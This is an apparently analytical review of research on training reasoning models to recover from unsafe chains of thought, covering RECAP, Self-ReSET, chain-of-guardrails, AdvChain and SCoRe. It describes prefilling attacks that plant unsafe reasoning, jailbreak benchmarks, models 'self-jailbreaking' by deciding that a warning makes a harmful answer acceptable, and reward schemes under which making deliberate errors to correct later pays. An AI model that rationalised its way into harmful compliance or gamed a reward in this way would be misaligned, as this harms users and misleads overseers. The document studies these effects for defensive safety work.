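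| Backtracking feedback | 24 | 18 | 1 |

(For the reset token, the first column is the separate model with ordinary training.)

With the tokens blocked, the model trained with backtracking feedback violated less often than both the instruction-tuned model and the one trained without backtracking (22%). So there is no sign that rewarding corrections made violations more common. The model also corrected about 17 of every 18 answers that would otherwise have contained a violation. It produced these violations itself, so its recovery looks robust.

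The blocked model may have recovered in ordinary text, which would hide some of its unsafe starts. The figures match those for the smallest Llama model (1 billion parameters), and Sel and colleagues do not report the test for larger ones. Longer training might also have changed the result, because the reward for avoiding violations shrinks as correction improves.

Sel and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning taught the model to avoid violations as well as correct them. The fall from 24% to 18% partly supports this, but the further fall to 1% depended on backtracking. They don't report how often violations arose before correction, although their critic had to identify deleted violations to assign rewards. Tracking that frequency during training would have shown whether the model was making fewer violations or just deleting more of them.

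## RECAP: reinforcement learning from planted unsafe reasoning

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its final answer. Developers train these models largely with reinforcement learning and often reward only the final answer, so a model can make and correct mistakes in its reasoning without a reset token.

Unsafe reasoning at the start can also lead to an unsafe answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Smith and colleagues (2026) took the first 200 words of reasoning from the smallest and least safe of DeepSeek's distilled models (1.5 billion parameters) and had larger models continue from them. They also gave the 32B model's reasoning to other models. The models mostly followed the reasoning they were given. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, the 1.5B model's reasoning lowered the 32B model's share of safe answers from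 72.2% to 35.1%, while the 32B model's reasoning raised the 1.5B model's share from 14.0% to 51.1%. Qwen3-4B's share fell from 95.2% unaided to 84.4% even with the 32B model's reasoning.

The paper, first released in October 2025, proposes RECAP (robust safety alignment via counter-aligned prefilling), a training method that rewards models for overriding planted unsafe reasoning.

### How the training works

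The main experiments used 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. Half of the requests in the first two groups came with up to 500 words of planted reasoning:

- For harmful requests, DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, which has little safety training, wrote five chains of thought, and Llama Guard picked out an unsafe one. If it judged all five safe, Peng and colleagues used the one it rated least safe, so some of the planted reasoning may be harmless.
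- For harmless requests, a version of the same model with a strong tendency to refuse wrote reasoning that argued for refusal.

The model in training then continues from the planted text 16 times. If it follows the planted reasoning, it ends with a harmful answer or a needless refusal and gets a low reward. The reward depends on the request and the final answer, not on the reasoning.

The learning algorithm is DAPO, a variant of GRPO. It gives attempt i, with reward Rᵢ, the advantage

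Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

and makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If all 16 attempts score well, or all score zero, DAPO drops the request.

The loss masks the planted reasoning. On requests without planted reasoning, the loss covers everything the model writes, including any unsafe start it recovers from.

### Why an outcome reward may stop discouraging unsafe starts

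If clean starts always end safely, they receive an average outcome reward 1 − r higher than unsafe starts do. This gap shrinks to zero as the recovery rate r approaches 1.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a more general result for GRPO. Let α be the chance of a correct answer after sound reasoning, and β the chance after flawed reasoning. If a share e of the attempts have flawed reasoning, then in large groups the average advantages are

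- e(α − β)/σ for sound reasoning, and
- −(1 − e)(α − β)/σ for flawed reasoning,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common as long as α is greater than β. Setting α = 1 and β = r gives the 1 − r argument.

Wen and colleagues expect the gap between α and β to widen during training, as flawed reasoning leads to correct answers less often. Recovery training works against this because it is designed to raise β.

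Dividing by σ softens the effect, since σ also shrinks when nearly every attempt succeeds. With an entry rate of 10%, raising the recovery rate from 20% to 90% makes 1 − r eight times smaller, but the average penalty for an unsafe start only about three times smaller, from 2.7 to 0.9. However, with 16 attempts per request, it also raises the share of groups with no violation from 26% to 85%, and those groups give DAPO no training signal.

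Planting weakens the pressure further, because a run that begins with planted reasoning can't reward the model for starting well. If q is the share of harmful requests with planted reasoning, the direct pressure against unsafe starts is roughly proportional to

(1 − q)(1 − r).

More planting lowers the first factor, and it also lowers the second if it improves recovery. Even so, the entry rate would rise only if something else favoured unsafe starts, such as a bonus for correcting them.

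There is a partial parallel in mathematics. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B Qwen model with an outcome reward and checked the reasoning behind its correct answers. Accuracy rose steadily, but about 30% of the correct solutions contained flawed reasoning throughout training. When they reduced the reward for these solutions, the share fell. Many of the flaws were guesses or skipped steps that the model never repaired, so this wasn't recovery in the usual sense. The incentive is similar, though, because correct solutions earn the same outcome reward whether or not their reasoning is flawed. Flawed reasoning probably became less common overall, since fewer solutions failed.

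### Results with and without planted reasoning

The next table gives results for DeepSeek's distilled 8B Llama model, averaged over three runs. The DAPO model was trained on the same requests without planted reasoning, so it is a proper control for the planting. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests disguised with role-play and similar tricks. The first three columns give the percentage of safe answers, and the last gives the percentage of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered helpfully.

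| Training | StrongREJECT, planted reasoning | StrongREJECT, nothing planted | WildJailbreak, nothing planted | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.05 | 57.83 | 24.40 | 90.40 |
| DAPO | 79.23 | 96.81 | 72.90 | 78.00 |
| RECAP | 98.70 | 99.68 | 88.75 | 91.87 |

RECAP made the model safer without making it refuse more harmless requests. The safety gain doesn't seem to be an artefact of the automatic judge, GPT-4o. Human annotators who scored 250 of the responses rated 92.8% safe after RECAP and 82.0% after DAPO.

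Peng and colleagues also tried the reset-token method on the same model. It reached 67.5% on StrongREJECT with planted reasoning and 74.0% on WildJailbreak. That method uses SFT and DPO, so any difference from RECAP may be due to reinforcement learning as much as to resets.

The WildJailbreak column is the most useful because the model writes all the reasoning itself and there is plenty of room to improve. Violations fell from 27.1% with DAPO to 11.3% with RECAP. Peng and colleagues don't report how often the reasoning turned unsafe, so the fall could come from fewer unsafe starts, better recovery or both.

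The figures do set an upper limit on the recovery rate. Since V = e(1 − r) and e can't exceed 1, r can't exceed 1 − V. The RECAP model therefore recovered from at most 88.75% of its own unsafe prefixes on WildJailbreak, compared with 98.7% of the planted ones on StrongREJECT. If half of its runs started unsafely, it recovered in only 77.5% of those. So after training, an outcome reward would still have discouraged unsafe starts on jailbreak prompts, though it would have had little effect on runs like the planted ones.

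The training curves fit this. With planted reasoning, RECAP reached near-perfect safety within the first few hundred updates, while DAPO improved slowly and levelled off much lower. On plain WildJailbreak prompts, DAPO was ahead at first, but its progress slowed while RECAP kept improving and overtook it.

The slow start is to be expected, because the RECAP model had only half as many harmful requests to practise starting well on. The later gains on plain prompts suggest that recovery from planted reasoning is not a good guide to recovery in general. If it were, the pressure against unsafe starts would have almost disappeared early in training, and those gains would be hard to explain. The model was still either getting better at recovering from its own errors or learning to avoid them. Running Llama Guard on the reasoning from the saved checkpoints would show which.

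The 1 − r argument also assumes that a recovered run receives exactly the same reward as a clean one. RECAP's main experiments used a continuous safety score, which can still be higher for the clean run if the recovered answer is slightly worse. With an all-or-nothing reward, RECAP scored 82.2% on WildJailbreak instead of 88.8%, while DAPO scored about 72.9% with either reward. Peng and colleagues attribute the benefit of continuous scores to denser feedback. Planting may make so many runs succeed that an all-or-nothing reward no longer distinguishes between them, but the difference in RECAP's scores could also be partly chance.

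The gain from planting may also depend on the model. When *Self-ReSET* repeated the comparison on WildJailbreak, RECAP scored higher than DAPO on the 8B Llama model (93.0% to 87.8%) but lower on Qwen3-8B (80.2% to 82.8%).

### How much reasoning to plant

The paper's most informative experiment varies the share of harmful requests that have planted reasoning. It uses the 8B Llama model and leaves out the mathematics problems, and none of the harmless requests have planted reasoning. Fortress is a set of 500 adversarial prompts written by experts. Only the first column uses planted reasoning at test time.

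| Share planted in training | StrongREJECT, planted | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | Fortress | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.54 | 99.04 | 69.15 | 71.32 | 90.40 |
| 25% | 95.21 | 99.36 | 67.15 | 71.92 | 96.00 |
| 50% | 96.46 | 98.72 | 79.25 | 80.40 | 92.00 |
| 75% | 96.81 | 99.04 | 85.79 | 85.18 | 91.16 |
| 100% | 97.44 | 98.72 | 80.40 | 82.66 | 89.80 |

Recovery from planted reasoning (first column) improves with each increase in the share of harmful requests that have it. Safety on the two sets of adversarial prompts peaks at a 75% share and then falls. Peng and colleagues write that every planted share improves safety over plain DAPO, but at 25% the WildJailbreak score is two points lower than plain DAPO's.

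They explain the drop in safety at a planted share of 100% by saying that the model never learns to begin safe reasoning on its own. In this report's terms, it has a high recovery rate but also a high entry rate. On WildJailbreak, violations rose from 14.2% at a planted share of 75% to 19.6% at 100%. Unless recovery got worse, the entry rate must have risen by at least 38%. Recovery improved slightly in the planted test, although that test uses direct requests rather than jailbreaks. The drop doesn't look like a general loss of caution, because the model also refused harmless requests more often.

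This is the paper's best evidence that more recovery training can mean more unsafe starts, but the size of the drop is uncertain. A model trained with DAPO and nothing planted scored 69.15 on WildJailbreak in this ablation but 63.40 in another. That 5.75-point gap is larger than the 5.39-point drop between 75% and 100%. Scores on Fortress also dropped, though by less, which makes a real decline somewhat more likely.

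Even if the rise in entry is real, it probably isn't licensed error, which would mean that the model starts unsafely more often *because* it can recover. At 100%, the model never practises starting its reasoning on a harmful request, so training does nothing directly to make unsafe starts less common. Less training in prevention could therefore explain a higher entry rate than at 75%. The experiment can't isolate the effect of learning to recover because it changes prevention and recovery together.

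The last row also shows an improvement on plain StrongREJECT requests. The model gave unsafe answers to 42.2% of them before training and to 1.3% after training in which every harmful request had planted reasoning. The similar test by Qi and colleagues started from zero violations, so it couldn't show an improvement.

The model may have learned to start safely, or only to recover from unsafe starts. If every violation passes through an unsafe prefix, the original entry rate was at least the original violation rate of 42.2%. If the entry rate had stayed at 42.2%, the model would have needed to recover 97.0% of the time for violations to fall to 1.3%. It recovered from 97.4% of the planted starts, so recovery alone could just about account for the whole improvement. But if the original entry rate was much higher than 42.2%, which is likely for a model that sometimes recovered even before training,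 unsafe starts probably became rarer too.

Lengthening the planted reasoning from 100 words to 500 raised the WildJailbreak score from 73.9% to 83.7%. At 700 words, that score fell to 80.6% and the model refused more harmless requests, although the Fortress score kept rising. Planted reasoning of 500 words is longer than most of what these models write about harmful requests. After RECAP training, the 14B model's reasoning averaged 262 tokens on StrongREJECT and 367 on WildJailbreak. The training thus gives the model more practice at recovering late in a long unsafe passage than at catching an error in its first few sentences.

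### Planting safe reasoning

Peng and colleagues also tried planting good reasoning, taken from a safety dataset called STAR-1. The results, again in percent of safe answers, were much worse than with nothing planted:

| Planted reasoning | StrongREJECT, planted | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | Fortress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 96.81 | 98.05 | 89.50 | 84.72 |
| None | 82.42 | 97.44 | 63.40 | 70.87 |
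| Safe | 57.83 | 71.88 | 33.85 | 65.87 |

When safe reasoning is planted, the model can earn a high reward just by continuing it. Often all 16 attempts succeed, and DAPO then drops the request. The model doesn't learn to write the planted reasoning either, because the loss excludes it. It therefore gets little practice at starting well and none at recovering. It scores closer to the untrained model than to the model trained with nothing planted.

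This is useful evidence about loss masking, because the model repeatedly had long passages of safe reasoning in its context yet seems to have learned little about producing such reasoning itself. Ordinary fine-tuning on STAR-1, which does train the model to write the reasoning, gave 75.5% on WildJailbreak, although the two set-ups differ in other ways. Masked unsafe reasoning probably teaches little imitation too, so RECAP is unlikely to raise the entry rate by making the model imitate the planted text. It could still raise the rate through the model's own recovered errors, which the loss does include.

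### More reflection in the middle of reasoning

After RECAP training, models question their own reasoning more often. In one example, the planted reasoning starts working out how someone might build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The DAPO model continues and lists the steps. The RECAP model instead questions why anyone would want to do this, points out that it is illegal, and turns to responsible behaviour.

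To count such cases, Peng and colleagues had GPT-4o look for reasoning in which the model revised an earlier claim or recognised that a statement was unsafe. These are the percentages for the 14B Qwen model:

| | DAPO | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, planted reasoning | 59.7 | 83.4 |
| WildJailbreak, nothing planted | 43.9 | 74.2 |

The first row shows better recovery, because every run starts from planted reasoning and the RECAP model objects to it more often. The second row is ambiguous, because a model will reflect more if it notices more of its errors or if it makes more errors.

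Let s be the chance that the model reflects after an unsafe start, and f the chance that it reflects after a clean one. The share of runs with reflection is then

es + (1 − e)f.

The planted test gives rough values for s of 59.7% for DAPO and 83.4% for RECAP. If neither model ever reflected after a clean start, the WildJailbreak figures would imply a clearly higher entry rate for RECAP (89%) than for DAPO (74%). But if the RECAP model also reflected in half of its clean runs, its entry rate would be 72%, slightly lower than DAPO's, and with more reflection in clean runs it could be far lower. RECAP's 74.2% is therefore compatible with more unsafe starts than DAPO, fewer, or the same number.

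Frequent reflection in clean runs is plausible. In mathematics, Kang and colleagues found that over 90% of reflections confirmed the answer the model already had, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. GPT-4o's criterion was narrower than confirmation, but a model could easily remark that a jailbreak prompt is unsafe without having reasoned unsafely first. Resolving this would require checking what came before each reflection. The model was recovering from an unsafe start if it had usually planned to comply first, but was careful from the outset if it had usually given a neutral summary of the request.

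The trained models can also recover without reflecting. In another test, Peng and colleagues replaced the entire chain of thought with unsafe reasoning and had the model go straight to its final answer. The 8B model still answered safely 98.1% of the time after RECAP training, compared with 70.3% after DAPO. When an attacker repeatedly told the RECAP-trained model to start again and planted the same reasoning each time, 97.4% of its answers were still safe after three rounds.

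This robustness is impressive, but it also makes the final answer depend much less on whether the reasoning was safe. After wholly unsafe reasoning, the 8B model gave an unsafe answer 29.7% of the time when trained with DAPO and 1.9% when trained with RECAP. If the same held for reasoning the model wrote itself, further training with an outcome reward would put about one-fifteenth as much pressure on it to keep that reasoning safe. That would be a problem wherever users can read the chain of thought, as they can with open-weight models, because a refusal at the end doesn't remove harmful instructions from the reasoning before it.

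## Self-ReSET: reinforcement learning from the model's own unsafe reasoning

RECAP plants reasoning written by another model, and this text stays the same as the model in training changes. Most other recovery methods also collect their unsafe passages in advance. According to *Self-ReSET*, these include corrective intervention, a 2025 method that inserts tokens such as "wait" to redirect flawed reasoning. Dongcheng Zhang and colleagues published *Self-ReSET* in May 2026 as an alternative that trains recovery on the model's own latest mistakes. In this respect it resembles DAgger.

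### How the training works

The training data consist of 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless requests, all of them direct rather than disguised as jailbreaks. Training repeats these steps:

1. The model answers a batch of 64 requests, with 16 attempts at each.
2. A guard model, Qwen3Guard-Stream, labels every token of the reasoning as safe, controversial or unsafe, judging all the text up to that point. Two adjacent tokens with a label other than "safe" make the reasoning unsafe.
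3. The software cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe point and stores the request and the unsafe prefix in a buffer. The buffer holds 256 prefixes, and once it is full, each new prefix replaces the oldest.
4. The next prompts come from the buffer. Training returns to plain requests only when the buffer is empty.
5. The model continues from each stored prefix 16 times. A safe final answer earns a reward of 1 and an unsafe one earns 0. For harmless requests, a refusal also earns 0.

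Self-ReSET trains with DAPO, as RECAP does, and computes the loss only on what the model writes after the stored prefix. Runs that start from the buffer never add to it, which keeps errors from compounding.

Because the buffer comes first, the amount of recovery training depends on the entry rate e. A batch of plain requests contains about 32 harmful ones, which makes 512 attempts. If the guard flags a share e of these, and training uses each stored prefix once, then recovery makes up

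512e / (64 + 512e) = 8e / (1 + 8e)

of all training prompts. This is 80% at an entry rate of 50%, 44% at 10% and 7% at 1%. The buffer's size stops the share from rising above 80%. As unsafe starts become rare, the buffer empties and the model goes back to practising on plain requests, so the dose of recovery training regulates itself. That should avoid the apparent problem with RECAP at a planted share of 100%, where the model never practised starting well.

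The amount of recovery training depends only on how often the model starts unsafely, though. If a model started unsafely in half of its attempts but always recovered, the buffer would keep filling, but the outcome reward would not lower the entry rate, as with RECAP.

### Safety on jailbreak prompts

The table gives the percentage of safe answers to adversarial prompts, with nothing planted. The first two models are DeepSeek's distilled ones.

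| Model and test | Untrained | DAPO | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, WildJailbreak | 48.1 | 70.5 | 74.9 | 91.3 |
| Qwen 7B, Fortress | 49.6 | 66.4 | 69.5 | 82.4 |
| Llama 8B, WildJailbreak | 48.8 | 87.8 | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| Llama 8B, Fortress | 48.0 | 74.2 | 81.5 | 87.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, WildJailbreak | 56.0 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, Fortress | 48.9 | 62.7 | 62.5 | 77.2 |

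All three models still answered at least 96.4% of the harmless XSTest requests, so excessive caution doesn't explain the gains. For the 7B Qwen model, the advantage was largely confined to jailbreaks. On HarmBench, a set of direct harmful requests, the model gave safe answers 85.1% of the time after Self-ReSET and 86.1% after DAPO.

The comparison is a little unfair to RECAP. Its code was not yet public, so Zhang and colleagues rebuilt it. They used the same all-or-nothing reward as for their own method, although Peng and colleagues had found that RECAP works better with a continuous safety score. On the other hand, DAPO and RECAP went through the training requests six times and Self-ReSET only three.

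Zhang and colleagues also planted reasoning that is hard to recognise as unsafe, because the harmful purpose enters gradually through steps that look harmless. After Self-ReSET, the distilled Qwen model answered safely in 23.5% of cases and the Llama model in 37%. No other method got above 10.5%. These are large improvements, but both models still failed to answer safely in most cases.

### Did unsafe starts become rarer?

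Zhang and colleagues emphasise the recovery rate r, the share of flagged reasoning traces that still lead to a safe answer. They calculated it from the models' own reasoning on WildJailbreak and Fortress, and it was much higher after Self-ReSET than after DAPO or RECAP. They had to count the flagged traces to calculate r, and dividing that count by the number of runs would give the entry rate, but they don't report the entry rate. They also don't report how many prefixes entered the buffer during training, which would have shown how the entry rate changed from batch to batch.

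A rough estimate is possible from other figures. Rearranging V = e(1 − r), which holds if every violation passes through an unsafe prefix, gives

e = V / (1 − r).

V comes from the WildJailbreak results. The chart of recovery rates on the models' own reasoning has no printed values, so r has to come from a test with planted prefixes, where the models continued from unsafe reasoning collected on WildJailbreak. The prefixes ranged from 50 tokens to the full trace.

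After Self-ReSET, the 7B Qwen model had a V of 8.7%. It recovered from 74.8% of the 50-token prefixes and 39.7% of the full traces. The estimated entry rate is therefore 8.7/0.252 = 34.5% with the first figure and 8.7/0.603 = 14.4% with the second. The same sums for the other models give these ranges, in percent:

| Estimated entry rate | Untrained | DAPO | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
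| Qwen 7B | 57–60 | 33–43 | 29–41 | 14–35 |
| Llama 8B | 59–62 | 16–26 | 12–25 | 15–30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45–48 | 29–40 | 33–50 | 26–40 |

The short prefixes probably make recovery look easier than it is, because some of the reasoning may not have turned unsafe within 50 tokens. The full traces make it look harder than it is, because the model can then recover only in its final answer.

On these estimates, all three models started unsafely less often after Self-ReSET than before training. But ordinary reinforcement learning with DAPO reduced unsafe starts by a similar amount in two of them, and Self-ReSET clearly reduced them more only in the 7B Qwen model. On Qwen3-8B, Self-ReSET had less than a third of DAPO's violation rate (4.9% against 17.2%) at about the same estimated entry rate, so nearly all of its advantage seems to come from better recovery. The estimates show no clear sign of licensed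 error, although their ranges are wide enough to include a moderate rise in unsafe starts.

These figures are inferences, and the values of r are the least reliable part. The published percentages are consistent with a single set of prefixes for each base model (131, 123 and 106 prefixes), so the trained models were apparently continuing old unsafe prefixes rather than ones they currently produce. The unsafe prefixes a model still produces after training probably occur on the requests it finds hardest. If it recovers from those less often than from the old ones, its true entry rate is lower than the estimate.

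### What the guard misses

A direct count would depend heavily on the guard. Zhang and colleagues compared its labels with GPT-4o's on 2,935 reasoning prefixes and found that 94.2% of its alarms were correct. However, the guard missed 904 unsafe prefixes and flagged 104 safe ones, which works out to about 35% of the unsafe prefixes and about 30% of the safe ones. Its alarms were mostly correct because nearly nine in ten of the prefixes were unsafe.

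If the guard flagged safe reasoning that often during training, the buffer would keep filling even for a model that never reasoned unsafely. False alarms would also inflate the measured recovery rate, since safe reasoning usually leads to a safe answer. Suppose a model's entry rate falls from 60% to 20%, but it still recovers from a fifth of its unsafe prefixes. With these error rates, and if safe reasoning always ends safely, the measured recovery rate would rise from 39% to 72%. Part of the improvement the paper attributes to recovery could therefore come from entering unsafe reasoning less often.

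(The safe prefixes in the comparison may have been unusually borderline, in which case false alarms would be rarer in practice.) The tests with planted reasoning avoid this problem and also show much better recovery, so at least some of the improvement is real.

Defining an unsafe prefix is also difficult. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a state from which "an unsafe completion becomes highly likely". By that definition, taken literally, a model that always recovers has no unsafe prefixes, so its entry rate is zero. Using a separate guard to judge prefixes avoids this problem because the guard applies the same standard before and after training.

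A simple count also doesn't measure how bad each start is, so unsafe starts could become much less harmful even if the entry rate stayed the same. In one test, the user requested a puzzle that hides a way to fool a breathalyser. The untrained Llama model considered one possible method after another. The Self-ReSET version called the request "a bit concerning", raised the possibility that the user was a student interested in countermeasures, and then decided to refuse. Zhang and colleagues classify the speculation about the student as an unsafe state, but it contains no instructions.

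### Unsafe reasoning behind safe answers

Other researchers have scored reasoning and answers separately. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, gave about 41,000 prompts, drawn from collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks, to each of 15 reasoning models. Two AI judges rated the reasoning and the answer from 1 to 5 on twenty kinds of harm, and a score of at least 4 on any of them counted as unsafe. This gives three kinds of failure:

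- In an "unsafe" case, both the reasoning and the answer are unsafe.
- In a "leak", unsafe reasoning comes before a safe answer.
- In an "escape", the reasoning looks safe but the answer is unsafe.

The entry rate, e, is the share of unsafe cases plus the share of leaks, and the recovery rate, r, is the share of leaks divided by that sum. Escapes have no visible unsafe prefix, so they make estimates of the entry rate from e = V/(1 − r) too high.

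On average, the reasoning scored as more harmful than the answers in all 15 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The largest gap was only 0.028 points, because most prompts produced little harm at either stage. But individual cases can be serious. When GLM-Z1-9B was asked how to poison someone's food, its reasoning covered doses, ways to mask the taste and how to avoid detection before it refused. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites earlier studies that also found reasoning less safe than the answers.

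Unsafe reasoning normally predicts unsafe answers well. *SafeRBench* (2025) reports a rank correlation of about 0.92 between the density of risky content in the reasoning and the risk level of the answer. Recovery training weakens this link by design, as RECAP did.

Reasoning models also seem to rarely change course unless trained to. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, cut reasoning traces after the first 20% and sampled several answers from each. Answers from the same trace usually agreed on whether to refuse. A simple classifier could predict the final decision from the model's internal state at the first token of reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. This is consistent with the Self-ReSET test, where models without recovery training recovered from only 3% to 18% of planted prefixes.

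These results suggest that reasoning can still look safe when the model is already likely to comply. A guard that reads only the text may therefore detect the unsafe start too late, and training from that point would teach the model to reverse a decision it had effectively already made.

A safety method can also work in different ways in different models. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026), fine-tuning on reasoning data taught a 3B model to think at length in 46% of its responses and a 7B model in 60%. Nearly all the harmful responses were among these. Adding a safety penalty had opposite effects on the two models:

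| | 3B, without penalty | 3B, with penalty | 7B, without penalty | 7B, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with long thinking | 46% | 100% | 60% | 18% |
| Harmful share of those responses | 42% | 10% | 39% | 42% |

The 3B model entered the risky state every time but usually ended safely, while the 7B model mostly avoided it. Long thinking isn't an unsafe prefix, so this is only loosely comparable to entering and recovering from one. Still, the difference between the models is a good reason not to assume that a fall in violations has the same cause in every model.

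Li and colleagues showed that it is practical to count unsafe reasoning before and after an intervention. They adjusted the internal states of three models as the models wrote, whenever those states looked closer to unsafe examples than to safe ones. In the best case, this reduced the number of unsafe reasoning traces by 77.2%. The method involves no recovery training, but the same count would work for Self-ReSET.

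### Rewriting flawed reasoning or correcting it afterwards

In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that when models gave unsafe answers to WildJailbreak prompts, they had usually recognised the danger first and then reasoned that they could answer anyway. They call this pattern self-jailbreak, and it accounted for 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's failures. Most often, the model decided that adding a warning would make the answer acceptable.

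Their training method, chain-of-guardrails, has two versions, both based on the model's own reasoning. Safety Backtrack keeps the flawed reasoning, masks it from the loss, and adds a self-check that leads to a safe answer. Safety Recomposition rewrites the flawed part and trains the model on the safe version. Backtrack is recovery training, whereas Recomposition corrects the decision that went wrong, as DAgger's labels do. These are the violation rates on WildJailbreak, in percent:

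| Model | Untrained | Safety Backtrack | Safety Recomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.8 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.0 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.2 | 8.8 | 3.2 |

Correcting the decision worked about as well as recovery in the smallest model and better in the two larger ones. With 250 test prompts, the differences in the larger models are only 9 and 14 answers, and on another attack the 14B model did slightly better with Backtrack. But Recomposition also has the advantage of training the model to reason safely as well as answer safely.

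Mao and colleagues also tested Backtrack on Qwen3-8B without the mask. The violation rate rose from 8.0% to 22.4% on WildJailbreak and from 26.8% to 59.8% under the PAIR attack. If the recovery rate was unchanged, the model must have entered unsafe prefixes nearly three times as often on WildJailbreak. Recovery may also have got worse, because the self-check made up a smaller part of the loss.

This differs from Ye and colleagues, who found that masking made no difference when they fine-tuned all the weights. Mao and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights, but with far less training. Another difference is that the flawed reasoning they trained on came from the model itself, so the unmasked loss reinforced errors the model already tended to make.

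In *AdvChain*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) deliberately include the errors in the loss. They took safe reasoning about harmful requests and had a stronger model insert a "temptation", a passage that starts to justify helping, followed by a correction. They made 800 of these examples and another 200 in which the reasoning wrongly hesitates over a harmless request and then continues. Every harmful request in the training data therefore comes with an unsafe passage that the model learns to write. If the model copied this pattern faithfully, its entry rate would be close to 100%.

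Self-ReSET still made the final answers safer. On jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, DeepSeek's distilled 7B model had a violation rate of 9.0% after Self-ReSET, compared with 17.3% after training only on 1,000 examples from STAR-1, the dataset that supplied the original safe reasoning. When Zhu and colleagues inserted text that turned the model's reasoning toward compliance, the rates were 9.3% with Self-ReSET and 54.7% with STAR-1 alone.

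Using these figures in e = V/(1 − r) doesn't give reliable entry rates, because the planted test is evidently easier to recover from than the model's own errors on jailbreak prompts. The formula gives an entry rate of about 96% after AdvChain and 32% after STAR-1, which would be a clear case of a model learning to make the errors in its training data. But for Qwen3-4B it gives more than 100% after either kind of training, which is impossible.

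Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate the safety of each reasoning step in their training examples, where the harm scores rise to a peak and then fall. Rating the trained model's own reasoning in the same way would show whether it has learned to produce that peak.

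## When correcting an error earns more than avoiding it

As a model gets better at recovering from bad starts, an outcome reward gives it less incentive to avoid them, but no incentive to make them. A bonus for improving on a first attempt can create that incentive, because a model that starts well has nothing to improve and so misses the bonus.

Researchers have used such bonuses to teach self-correction in mathematics and coding. The model gives a complete first answer and then a second one, so the share of wrong first answers corresponds to the entry rate. Papers in this area usually report that share, so their evidence on entry is more direct than most of the evidence from safety training.

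### When a deliberate error pays

Suppose a model answers a question twice, and each attempt scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Call the scores s₁ and s₂. The reward is the final score plus a bonus of b times the improvement:

s₂ + b(s₂ − s₁)

| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 + b |
| Right | Wrong | −b |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

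Now take a question that the model can get right the first time. Let k be the chance that it keeps a right answer on the second attempt, and c the chance that it fixes a deliberate error. Starting with the right answer earns k − b(1 − k) on average, and starting with an error earns c(1 + b). The error pays when

c > k − b/(1 + b).

With no bonus (b = 0), making an error earns more reward than avoiding it only if the model is more likely to fix an error (probability c) than to keep a right answer (probability k). With b = 1, the condition becomes c > k − 0.5, so a model that keeps 95% of its right answers earns more by making any error it has more than a 45% chance of fixing.

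If attempts that begin with an easily corrected error earn the most reward, reinforcement learning makes such errors more common. The model doesn't need to plan them, so "deliberate" is only shorthand.

Rewarding the first attempt as well makes errors less attractive. If a right first answer earns an extra w, the condition becomes

c > k − (b − w)/(1 + b).

| Reward | Right, then right | Wrong, then right | An error pays when |
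|---|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 1 | 1 | c > k |
| Final score, b = 1 | 1 | 2 | c > k − 0.5 |
| Both scores, no bonus | 2 | 1 | never |
| Both scores, b = 1 | 2 | 2 | c > k |
| Both scores, b = 10 | 2 | 11 | c > k − 0.82 |

When the total includes both scores and b = 1, it simplifies to 2s₂, so the bonus cancels the reward for the first attempt. A correct first answer raises the total by itself only if w is larger than b.

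### SCoRe: a large bonus without worse first answers

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) used a bonus of b = 10. Its method, SCoRe, was used to train two Google models that are now long out of date, Gemini 1.5 Flash on mathematics and Gemini 1.0 Pro on code. The model gives a first answer, reads an instruction saying there might be an error, and answers again. The instruction doesn't reveal whether the first answer was right.

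The problem they set out to solve was almost the opposite of licensed error. When they rewarded right answers without a bonus, the model learned to give the best first answer it could and then hardly ever change it. On the training questions, this earns as much as real self-correction does. SCoRe works against it in two stages:

1. In the first stage, only the second attempt earns a reward. A penalty on the KL divergence from the original model keeps the first attempts close to what they were.
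2. In the second stage, both attempts earn a reward, and the second also receives ten times the improvement.

The penalty in the first stage holds the entry rate roughly constant while the model practises recovery. Kumar and colleagues added it to stop the model from improving its first answers instead of learning to correct them, but it would also stop those first answers from getting worse. The penalty is much weaker in the second stage (0.01 instead of 0.1 on mathematics), so it can't be the main protection against worse first answers there.

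The next table gives the results in percent. The last two columns follow from the published figures.

| | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, before | 52.6 | 41.4 | 9.7 | 70.0 |
| Mathematics, after | 60.0 | 64.4 | 14.5 | 97.7 |
| Code, before | 53.7 | 56.7 | 17.1 | 90.9 |
| Code, after | 52.4 | 64.6 | 31.9 | 94.3 |

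On mathematics, the share of wrong first answers fell from 47.4% to 40.0%. On code, it rose slightly, by two of the 164 problems in the HumanEval benchmark.

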